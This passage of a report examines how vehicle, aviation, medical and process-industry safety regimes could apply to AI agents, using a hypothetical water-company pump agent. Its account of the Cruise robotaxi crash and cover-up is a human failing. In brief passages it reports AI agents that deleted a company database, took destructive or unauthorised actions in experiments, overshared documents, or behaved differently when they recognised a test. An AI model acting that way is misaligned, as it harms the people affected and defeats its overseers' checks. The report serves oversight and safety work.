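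The Act creates two duty holders. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle able to pass the test. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* says this entity will typically be the carmaker or the software developer. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge on board, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Both the entity and the operator must be competent, financially sound and of good repute.

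In the pump example, the integrator resembles the self-driving entity and the water company resembles the operator. A similar law for agents would give the integrator a continuing public duty. In the hilltop case, the main legal constraints on the integrator were its contract and the risk of a negligence claim.

Some vehicles will still need a person who can take over. While the car drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car needs to hand back control, it must give enough warning, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if the person does not respond. An existing United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds' warning. The water company could apply the same three conditions whenever its agent hands a problem to the duty engineer. An agent that left the pumps at a dangerous setting while it waited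 for help would fail the second condition.

The government may suspend an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law, fails to meet a requirement or can no longer pass the test. It may also suspend one on suspicion while it investigates. It has not yet decided which software updates will need fresh approval. The Department for Transport asked the public about this in December 2025, in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Supplier updates, the biggest problem for the pump agent, are therefore an unresolved issue for cars too.

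### Where the law stood in 2026

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. The government published a draft statement of safety principles only in June 2026, and it cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement. CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026. As Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Uber and the British company Wayve chose the older private hire licence when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. That licence requires a driver who is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while software does the driving. No operator had by then completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. For now,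 these drivers carry the kind of responsibility that the Act is meant to move to companies.

The UK government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that vehicles be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The government decided against a numerical target because early services would be too small to show whether they had met one. Instead, the ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design.

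The water company is also short of data, so it could describe what a careful and competent duty engineer does. For example, the engineer would ring the repair crew before slowing a pump in a district where work is under way. Assessors could then stage that situation and see whether the agent checks for closures. The result would be weaker evidence for an agent than for a car, because the agent may behave differently if the situation looks like a test.

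### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover, but not how well the vehicle must drive. It lists topics and common mistakes, and the developer must address each relevant one or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the case.

The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose a developer claims that its car rarely passes a cyclist with less than a metre to spare. The indicator would count how often that happens on the road, and a count above the stated limit would mean the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer must also reconsider the affected parts of the safety case when the vehicle or its surroundings change.

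UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Its method would transfer well to agents because it does not depend on a particular technology. Its lists would need rewriting, with entries for passwords left exposed and readings that have stopped updating instead of those for cyclists and road markings.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Both the taxi and the company responded badly. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, reconstructs what followed in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

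The paths the taxi had predicted for the pedestrian and the other car could cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian entered its lane, but it sent the command to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact. The taxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

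The taxi pulled over as a safety measure, to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". This was the wrong response because the taxi had mistaken the collision for a side impact. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. Safety measures, including the water company's fallback, therefore need their own hazard analysis. A conventional controller that speeds up a pump whenever the agent stops could injure a crew working on an open main.

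Cruise's managers then failed to learn what their own contractors had seen. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds and could see and hear the event. The company first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team in San Francisco did not establish that the taxi had dragged someone until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Staff had a written response plan but set it aside as "too manually intensive" and focused on media coverage.

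More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators that day. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, staff tried to show federal officials a video, but technical difficulties kept the crucial part from playing. They sent a full copy later that day, but the company's written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash. Koopman notes that a paralegal drafted the first report with little oversight, and that two senior staff approved a draft with the same omission.

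California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, under a three-year agreement that also required a safety compliance programme. Koopman thinks Cruise's poor disclosure did more than the crash to force the shutdown. Koopman's account relies on reports that Cruise commissioned, so parts of it may be too favourable to the company.

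Britain's Act would address this failure directly. A company commits a crime if it gives the government misleading safety information or withholds information it has to provide. The government may also require the company to nominate an individual responsible for that information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty of it too and faces up to five years in prison, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. As with the Senior Managers regime in banking, investigators would know whom to question. The water company can copy the arrangement without waiting for a law, by having a named manager compare every incident report with the raw records before it is sent.

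### How safe are driverless taxis?

Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, and its chief executive justified this partly by the company's overall safety record. A single crash is weak evidence against such a record, but the record must cover a great deal of driving to be reliable. Waymo, the largest American operator, has the most driverless mileage. Its taxis had covered about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

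Waymo calculates that its taxis had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone, though even 85% would be a large improvement. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, which implies about 78 instead of 435. This estimate is more precise because it is based on more crashes, but they are less serious on average.

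This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis are safer than average drivers where they operate. It is the company's own comparison, but it agrees with earlier peer-reviewed research, cited by the UK government, that found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The evidence has limits:

- Quartz (2026) points out that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.
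- American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. That is too few for a precise comparison of fatal crashes.
- The comparison is with average drivers, whereas Britain proposes to require the standard of careful and competent ones.
- The miles cover many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

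The evidence may not apply in other places either. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) found operators' safety claims unconvincing for London because they rest on studies in American cities. The draft British principles also call for data from comparable locations and drivers. A water company should be just as cautious when a supplier offers another utility's good record as evidence, especially if that utility has newer pipes or more staff.

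### Aviation's levels of autonomy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people keep. At level 1, the AI assists. It may highlight nearby aircraft on a display (1A) or suggest an airport for an emergency landing (1B), but the pilot decides. At level 2, people and AI work as a team. The AI carries out tasks under the pilot's direction (2A) or makes and implements decisions while the pilot supervises (2B). At level 3, the AI decides and acts, and a person either steps in only when alerted (3A) or does not supervise it (3B).

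The pump agent would fall into several levels, as it does in the table of authority. It resembles level 1B when it asks the engineer for permission, and is closer to 3A when it makes small changes that nobody reads beforehand.

EASA's guidance of March 2024 goes only up to level 2 and covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal for rules on AI, which would turn this work into detailed specifications. It planned a second proposal to adapt those specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA is starting with AI that assists people and has not yet addressed the arrangement under which the pump agent does most of its work.

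Aviation's treatment of design changes may be more useful. A company that designs an aircraft has to show that the aircraft is safe before EASA certifies it. European rules class later design changes as minor or major. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, but major ones need EASA's approval. For the water company, every new language model should count as a major change, because its effects are so hard to predict.

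Airlines and manufacturers must also report many kinds of safety events, including some that hurt nobody, generally within 72 hours. A similar duty for AI agents would reveal far more about them than the American AI laws, which mostly exclude near misses.

### Two safety cases for one medical system

In English health care, both the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it must assess the risks, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The standard DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to adopters. For a prescribing program, the developer might ask whether the software could display the wrong dose, while the hospital would ask what happens on a ward where nurses also keep paper charts.

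The developer and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists hazards and their controls, and write a clinical safety case report. Each also needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The developer must update its safety case when a change affects safety, and the hospital must consider how the change affects its patients.

This division would have helped in the hilltop case. Neither the integrator nor the water company could have relied on the other's analysis alone. The integrator would have had to record as a hazard that the agent treated frozen readings as accurate, and the water company would have had to explain how it controlled that hazard at its own pumping stations.

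The standards are mandatory but old. The current version of NHS England's *DCB0129* (2018) dates from June 2018, before hospitals used today's language models. NHS England began a review in December 2024, citing AI as one reason, as Digital Health reported in *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The responses will inform the revision.

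Rewriting the standards will not be enough if organisations ignore them. In January 2025, clinical safety officers warned that past failures to comply could put patients at risk, according to a Mediformatica news item. A hospital that skips its share of the safety work leaves the gap that dividing the work was meant to close.

A commission on AI in health care reported in September 2026. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed the commission's emphasis on regulating AI throughout its life, with shared responsibility and clear accountability. HSSIB has also begun investigating AI that listens to hospital consultations, because its use is growing faster than understanding of its effect on patient safety.

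To handle frequent updates to medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each must pass and the likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that is periodically retrained on new scans. It would not cover a supplier replacing the pump agent's model with a new one if nobody had described how the two differ.

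### Barriers in the process industry

Oil and gas companies guard against major accidents by placing barriers between a hazard and the harm it could cause. Norwegian law requires them to set up and maintain these barriers. Engineers often draw them in a "bow-tie" diagram, with an unwanted event in the middle, preventive barriers on the left and barriers that limit the damage on the right. At the water company, the event might be low pressure. The software that blocks dangerous commands would go on the left, and a warning to customers to boil their water would go on the right.

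Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, extend this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They identify three roles for AI. It can be a barrier itself, for instance by shutting down equipment. It can affect how well a technical barrier works, for instance by monitoring its condition. It can also affect how well people perform a safety-critical task, for instance by diagnosing a fault when too many alarms sound at once.

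The second role reveals a danger in combining the pump agent's jobs. The agent sets pump speeds and also raises maintenance orders, which may include inspections of the mechanical valves that relieve high pressure. If it neglected those inspections for months and then chose a bad pump speed, it would have both weakened the barrier and created the need for it. The company should therefore schedule relief valve inspections independently of the agent's recommendations.

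Ringstad and colleagues also warn that companies have plenty of data from normal operation but little from accidents, so an AI system may be least reliable when a barrier is most needed. They criticise existing approaches to AI risk for either testing a model in laboratory-like conditions or presenting so many requirements that companies struggle to comply. Their own approach starts from the barriers at a particular site, but it is still a framework, and they say it needs practical tools and methods.

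### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage the AI they develop or use. To meet it, an organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its AI systems and correct problems. An outside body can audit these arrangements and issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years with yearly checks.

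The certificate applies to the management system and does not show that any particular agent is safe. A water company could use the standard to organise its responsibilities and records, and could ask its suppliers for certificates, but it would still need a safety case for the pump agent. The certificate also does not by itself establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) describes a separate European standard, prEN 18286, that is being developed for the Act's quality management requirements.

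| Regime | Who holds the duty | What they must show | What triggers re-approval | Who watches operation | What would transfer to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act (not fully in force) | Self-driving entity; operator if nobody is in charge on board | Safe and legal driving in stated places and conditions | Wider use; rules for software updates undecided | Both companies, a regulator and no-blame inspectors | A continuing duty on the supplier; a named person for safety information |
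| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Developer | A complete safety case, independently assessed | Any change that affects the case | Developer, through indicators tied to claims | Lists of known mistakes; measurable claims |
| European aviation (AI rules proposed) | Aircraft designer, then airline | Compliance with certification rules before use | Major design changes | Airlines and designers, through mandatory reports | Levels of authority; minor and major changes |
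| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer and health organisation | A hazard log and safety case from each | Changes that affect clinical safety | Both, through their hazard logs | Linked safety cases from supplier and deployer |
| Barrier management | Company operating the site | Barriers that work and are as independent as practicable | Changes that could weaken a barrier (as in management of change) | Site operator and safety regulator | Keeping the agent away from the barriers that guard against it |
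| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | A working system for managing AI | Expiry of the certificate; major changes to the management system | Internal and outside auditors | Roles, records and regular review |

### Why a bounded task matters

All of these regimes except ISO/IEC 42001 work only if someone can state what the machine is for. A car drives on specified roads, a prescribing program helps clinicians prescribe, and a barrier prevents or limits a particular event. But a general-purpose agent might adjust pumps, write to customers and order chemicals, all in the same day.

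It is hard to know what evidence of safety would be enough when a task has no clear bounds. Waymo's 271 million miles are informative because next month's journeys will resemble last month's, but they would not show how the same software would perform off-road. An open-ended task also lacks a human benchmark. Regulators can describe a careful and competent driver because millions of people drive, but few people do the mixture of jobs that a company might give a general-purpose agent. The safe response to a failure also depends on the task, so no single fallback would suit everything the agent does.

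Human professionals also do open-ended work. A hospital does not test a doctor on every possible patient, but relies on the doctor's training and ability to recognise an unfamiliar case and refer it to someone else. Companies cannot yet rely on agents to do the same, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

Driving is also a less limited task than it looks. When Cruise's staff discussed whether the taxi should have been able to track the pedestrian through the crash, some called the situation an "insane hypothetical", even though it had just happened. Limiting a task reduces surprises but does not eliminate them.

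Approval should therefore apply to a particular use of a model. The language model behind the pump agent could do many other things, but the agent's task is fairly limited, and separate software can enforce those limits. If the company later wants the agent to order chlorine as well, it should treat that as a new use with its own hazard analysis and safety case.

This solution is harder to apply to the coding agents inside AI companies, because they write whatever software people request and nobody can list those tasks in advance. Developers can still limit which systems an agent may access and which of its changes take effect without review. The rules for cars, aircraft and medical software offer developers useful ways to divide duties and disclose failures, but they do not provide a ready-made test of whether an agent is safe enough.

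## Does managing AI agents require a paradigm shift?

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical software have mostly adapted existing rules. Some researchers think AI agents need more than adapted rules, and they usually call this a "paradigm shift". The phrase can mean anything from new paperwork to a new science, so it needs a definition before anyone can test the claim.

### A test for the claim

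The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who made the word "paradigm" popular, used it for the shared methods and examples that tell scientists which questions to ask and which answers to accept. By analogy, a new paradigm in safety management would change at least one of these:

- what people analyse when they look for danger;
- what they accept as evidence that something is safe;
- who, or what, can hold a safety role.

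A paradigm is failing when competent people follow the established method carefully and still get the wrong answer. If a hazard study misses a stuck sensor because nobody listed stuck sensors, the team needs to add an entry to its checklist, which would not be a paradigm shift.

Safety management has been through paradigm shifts before. STPA changed what engineers analyse, and Lord Robens's reforms changed who decides how to control a risk, both for reasons unrelated to AI agents. A company that never adopted those changes may need to change a great deal before it can manage an agent, even if the profession as a whole does not.

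### The case for extending existing practice

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) states that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers must supplement them. It describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. It separately analyses how the system could form a false picture of the world and which decisions would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. STPA analysts make much the same division when they look for causes. A safety engineer could ask the same questions about a human operator.

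These analyses feed into two longer procedures for building a safety case. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight phases, from defining where it will work to verifying that it is safe there. One phase covers what the system should do when it is outside its intended conditions and handing control to a person is impractical. AMLAS covers the parts that engineers train on data. Engineers have used it on a satellite system that detects wildfires, and a team unconnected to AMLAS's developers used it on a car's emergency brake.

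McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. AMLAS also expects developers to check the training data and the learning process. A water company that buys access to a language model can't see either, though it could use AMLAS for a small leak detector it trained itself. McDermid and colleagues make a larger concession, which is that the long-established account of how faults lead to errors and then to failures needs reconsidering for machine learning. Methods such as FMEA rely on that account.

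In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are less novel than people assume. (AUC is a measure of a model's accuracy, and the title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars.) They say the makers of these systems are repeating six known mistakes: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over safety, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators.

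Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. When a test by its risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed. A water company would make the same mistake if it found that its engineers were answering alarms too slowly and raised the permitted response time.

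Kroll and colleagues also point to the success of site reliability engineering, the discipline large internet companies use to keep complicated, constantly changing software running. Its main tool is the "error budget". For example, a service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The budget works because managers commit to it before they are under pressure to launch. The water company could set a yearly budget for hazardous commands that its checking software blocks, and refuse to widen the agent's authority once the agent exceeds it. It should not set a budget for illnesses, because site reliability engineering accepts some failure, while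 safety management aims to prevent such losses altogether.

The researchers drew the six mistakes from disasters they had selected, leaving out companies that rushed and had no accidents, so the cases cannot show how much each mistake raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues are right that surprising behaviour is common in complex software, but evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, is harder to fit into their account. Conventional software can also recognise tests. Until American regulators exposed the practice in 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions only while the tests were running. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that code, so investigators could look for it. Nobody writes evaluation awareness into a language model, so inspectors cannot find it by reading the code.

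### The case for reforming the whole system

Kroll and colleagues want companies to change how they are run, so they have much in common with researchers who think safety work focuses too much on technology. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Nancy Leveson's work. The central lesson is that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe.

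Dobbe's clearest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. The authorities used a system that classified families by risk. A more accurate system would have picked out fewer innocent families, but Dobbe argues that the government also failed to consider what a false accusation would do to a family, or to provide a proper way to challenge one.

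Dobbe also lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a working model of whatever it controls. The duty engineer who supervises the pump agent has the first three but lacks the fourth after every update, because nobody can reliably predict how the new version will behave. More training would not supply that model. Leveson's design principles are more useful here: several ways to intervene, changes in small steps, and errors that people can see in time to reverse them.

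Recent experiments suggest that conditions within an organisation affect the behaviour of its AI agents as well as its staff. *Workerville* (2026) took ideas from the study of human behaviour at work, such as the influence of colleagues' norms, and tested them on six AI models. Every class of condition tested made unsafe behaviour more common, by 21.4 to 47.5 percentage points across three kinds of harm, including destructive operations and unauthorised disclosure. The increase appeared in all six models. These were experiments rather than observations of real companies, so the size of the effect at a water company could be quite different. But a company that tests its agent only in calm conditions with clear instructions may miss the conditions that make unsafe behaviour more likely.

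The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, published a broader review of 333 sources on infrastructure, workers and the environment, *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele et al., 2026). The review concludes that technical assurance misses many of AI's wider effects. For example, self-driving electric cars might emit 8% more greenhouse gas over their lifetimes than ordinary electric cars, because people travel further when travel is easier. The search took only 20 days, and the sources include news reports and social media posts as well as academic papers. The review is mainly about side effects, so it gives little support to the claim that organisational failings cause most accidents.

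Its practical advice is nevertheless useful to a water company. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, suggests that buyers use their purchasing power to demand information from suppliers, and that narrow AI may be easier to assure than general-purpose models. A conventional program using a formula engineers can read might achieve most of the pump agent's energy savings. Procedures such as SACE start once somebody has proposed an autonomous system, so a company that relied on them alone might never ask whether it needed one.

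This position makes it hard to know where an analysis should stop. One that includes the supplier's working conditions, the regulator and the national economy will never be finished. Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect the strategies to be easy to apply to AI.

### The case for a new category

An AI agent does not belong on a company's equipment register or its staff list. It lacks the specification and inspection interval that equipment has, and, unlike most employees, it may not remember yesterday's instructions or want to keep its job. Xian and colleagues quote Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, as predicting that IT departments will become human resources departments for AI agents. They also point out that managers set an employee's goals, while an agent's goals come from its user or its provider.

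*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for this position. A large technology company gave an agent its own account and placed it in more than 20 teams. It could read their chats and documents, file bug reports and schedule meetings without being asked. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses. The researchers then interviewed 17 people from 11 teams.

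Some found the agent indispensable. It uncovered a bug that one engineer thought no human would have found. But it also treated old notes as current policy, tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bug reports, and shared a link to an unfinished poster that its author did not want anyone to see. One engineer compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. Another noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the request and did nothing. This could be dangerous in a control room, where the duty engineer may think a problem is being dealt with because the pump agent has acknowledged the alarm.

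Qadri and colleagues conclude that such an agent is a new "non-human organizational actor", neither a tool nor a teammate. They recommend separate permissions, clear chains of responsibility and a simple way to undo its actions. The people they interviewed also wanted agents to earn their independence, as a new colleague does.

Their own findings show why that is difficult. A person who can solve hard technical problems can usually handle simple office etiquette too, so managers reasonably extend trust from one task to another. The agent, however, was excellent at some tasks and poor at others that looked easier. The water company should therefore give its agent authority over one type of command at a time, once the agent has shown it can handle that type.

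The study has limits. Some of its authors built the agent, although they had no part in choosing the interviewees or analysing the interviews. The agent was designed to be friendly and to act on its own initiative, and a quieter one might have caused less trouble. The researchers were studying teamwork, so they did not measure safety.

Treating an agent as a machine with an operator can also lead to unworkable rules. A practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) insisted that a human must validate any change an agent makes to machinery settings. For the pump agent, approving every change would take an engineer 20 hours a day.

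Laws can have a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act treats AI as a set of separate products whose risks people can identify in advance, whereas an agent's risks often appear when somebody gives it a new tool or uses it in a new setting. Responsibility is even harder to organise when agents from different companies interact. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the water company's agent exchanges messages with a contractor's scheduling agent, the company can no longer control the whole arrangement by itself and would need an agreement with the contractor about what each agent may ask the other to do. Safety managers already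 make such agreements about contractors' staff, so this part of the problem is less new than it looks.

### Safety-II: studying work that goes well

Erik Hollnagel, the Danish safety researcher who devised FRAM, proposed a different kind of shift. He calls the traditional approach of studying accidents and trying to reduce them "Safety-I". "Safety-II" means studying how work usually succeeds in changing conditions, and helping it succeed more often. Chris Ansell makes a related point about AI in *The AI Two-Step*, citing the researcher Carl Macrae's advice to build "positive" capabilities for resilience as well as reducing risk.

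Safety-II is most useful before an agent takes over a job. Suppose the duty engineers usually ring the repair crew before slowing a pump, although no procedure tells them to. The pump records show the change in speed but not the call. An agent that learned the job from those records would leave out the step that kept the water safe. An analyst who studied only accidents might also miss the calls, because they had prevented accidents from happening.

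Safety-II is less useful as a guide to the agent's own behaviour. It values people's ability to adapt when a procedure does not fit, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also adapting to an unexpected problem. The water company should give its engineers room to improvise, but its agent very little. Leveson also objects that Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have always studied normal operation. That may be true of good engineers, but many companies still investigate only when something has gone wrong.

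### Where the positions agree and conflict

Supporters of all these views would advise the water company to analyse the whole network, name someone accountable for the agent, limit its permissions, monitor it in operation and learn from near misses, but they disagree about three decisions.

A traditional safety case may include a claim such as "fewer than one hazardous change in 10,000", but one of Leveson's lessons is that probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk. The company can use both approaches if it applies them to different decisions. It should block the worst commands however unlikely they are, and use the hazardous-change rate to compare versions of the agent.

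Extending existing safety practice usually means writing more documents. Kroll and colleagues think documents help only if people use them to make decisions, and can otherwise become a ritual. They also doubt that appointing an official critic helps much, because in experiments a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was insincere. The team that challenges the pump agent's safety case should therefore include people who have real doubts and the power to delay the launch.

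Qadri and colleagues recommend giving an agent more powers gradually as it proves itself. Security specialists who treat models as insiders would permanently withhold some powers. The water company can follow both approaches by keeping every command in the "never" row of its table of authority there permanently, and moving commands between the other rows as the agent proves itself.

### Applying the test

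Agents have only slightly changed *what people analyse*. STPA already covers any controller, human or otherwise, that might give a dangerous command. The *Workerville* results suggest also testing how workload, instructions and neighbouring agents affect an agent's choices.

*Evidence* has changed much more. *AI and safety management* (Marsden and Steyer, 2025) says that traditional software assurance techniques do not apply to large neural networks. Even a tester who follows an established procedure perfectly can get misleading results, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, or its model may be updated overnight. But investigators can also get a new kind of evidence by rerunning an agent's decision with one fact changed.

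Roles have partly changed. An agent can perform safety tasks, but it cannot hold a legal duty or accept a residual risk, and proposals for accountable agents do not change that. But companies do need a new kind of record, and someone whose job is to track each agent's identity, permissions and version.

The case for a paradigm shift is therefore strong for evidence but weak for the rest of safety management. Saying that the whole field needs one could do harm if it persuaded managers that management of change and safety cases were obsolete. The table lists what a company can keep and what it has to add.

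| Task | Current practice | Extended practice | New practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | List the ways equipment can fail | Use STPA on the agent, engineers and repair crews | Test how the agent's surroundings change its choices |
| Evidence before launch | Factory tests and operating records | Simulated faults and a trial in which the agent only recommends | Estimate how far suspicion of a test changes behaviour; set results to expire with the model version |
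| Approving changes | Review new equipment and procedures | Review prompts, tools and staffing too | Withdraw authority automatically when the model changes |
| Supervision | An operator watches alarms | A table of authority and planted requests | Software that enforces limits faster than a person could |
| Roles | Equipment register and staff list | A director who answers for the agent | A register of agents, each with an owner and an expiry date |
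| Investigation | Interviews and equipment logs | Keep the model, prompts and sensor data | Rerun the decision many times with altered evidence |

### An order for the water company

The company cannot do all this at once, so it makes sense to start with steps that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful whichever position is right. The timings here are invented.

| Stage | What the company does | People and skills |
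|---|---|---|
| Month 1: decide | Compare the agent with a conventional program; name the accountable director | Director, operations manager, and somebody able to question a supplier's technical claims |
| Months 2–3: analyse | Study the two worst losses; watch night shifts; search for exposed passwords | Safety engineer with about 40 hours of STPA training, duty engineers, a repair crew member, a security specialist |
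| Months 4–5: build limits | Install the checking software, separate logs, stop procedure and fallback controller | Control engineer, and a software developer who did not build the agent |
| Months 6–10: trial | Let the agent recommend settings while engineers decide; record how often each is wrong | Duty engineers and a part-time statistician |
| Month 11: limited authority | Allow small changes at one station, in the daytime | Duty engineer, and a second engineer to check samples |
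| Later: expand or withdraw | Add hours, commands or stations one at a time; remove checks that have proved useless | Director, head of water quality, safety engineer |

The limits come before the trial so that engineers can test them against real recommendations. Night work comes late because only one engineer is on duty at night.

The company also has to pay for supervision once the agent is running. Reports, approvals and sampling take 196 minutes a day, or about 1,190 hours a year. If an engineer works 1,650 hours a year and costs £60,000, that is roughly £43,000 for each site. The agent would have to save at least that much in electricity to cover this cost, and a conventional program might need much less supervision.

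### Does formal safety management reduce harm?

Safety management is worth extending to AI agents only if it works, and the evidence that it does is weaker than its place in law suggests. Thomas (2012) reviewed this evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*. Of the 2,009 articles found, 37 met the review's criteria. Only 14 of these concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, while the other 23 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries.

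Nineteen studies used objective measures, such as accident rates or observed behaviour. Most of the studies of workplace injuries found some benefit, and two found significantly fewer accidents at companies with certified systems. Only four of them looked at rare catastrophes, with mixed results. A study of British offshore platforms linked management commitment to lower accident rates. But a European audit tool could not predict leaks or injuries, and an American study found no real relationship between a site's everyday safety and its catastrophic accidents.

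The remaining 18 studies relied on self-reports. Many asked about both safety management and safety in the same questionnaire, so a cheerful employee might rate both highly. Companies that seek certification may already be more careful, which weakens comparisons between companies. Thomas found one randomised trial, but it did not measure whether safety improved.

Thomas says in the report's summary that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents, but concludes in the discussion that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question. The more cautious conclusion fits the studies better. *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013), a magazine article on the review, asked whether the idea had been "oversold".

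Other reviews have also found a shortage of evidence on safety management systems. Robson, Clarke and colleagues' *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007) started with more than 4,000 papers. By Thomas's count, 13 met its criteria, and only three of those had comparison groups. The Institute for Work & Health's summary of that project, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management systems*, describes the published evidence as insufficient. Researchers were still looking for evidence in health care in 2025, when Patient Safety Learning's *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* described a review covering five countries. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* reports that many experts credit these systems with improvements, but that a shortage of suitable statistics makes this hard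 to demonstrate.

Rare accidents are very hard to study. According to the safety case's figures, a hazardous change gets past the checking software about once every 14 years at each site. To test whether better safety management halved that rate, researchers would need to see about 68 such events by the usual standards for a trial, roughly 45 in one group of sites and 23 in the other. That would take about 620 sites in each group for a year. A trial that measured illness would have to be much larger, because most hazardous changes hurt nobody.

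Defenders of safety management often reply that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. Thomas accepts part of this argument. To prevent a repeat of an accident, a company has to find out what caused it, so it needs investigations whether or not a trial supports them. The argument works for measures with an obvious mechanism, such as software that blocks a dangerous command, but is less convincing for an annual policy statement or a fourth signature on a form.

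### Safety clutter

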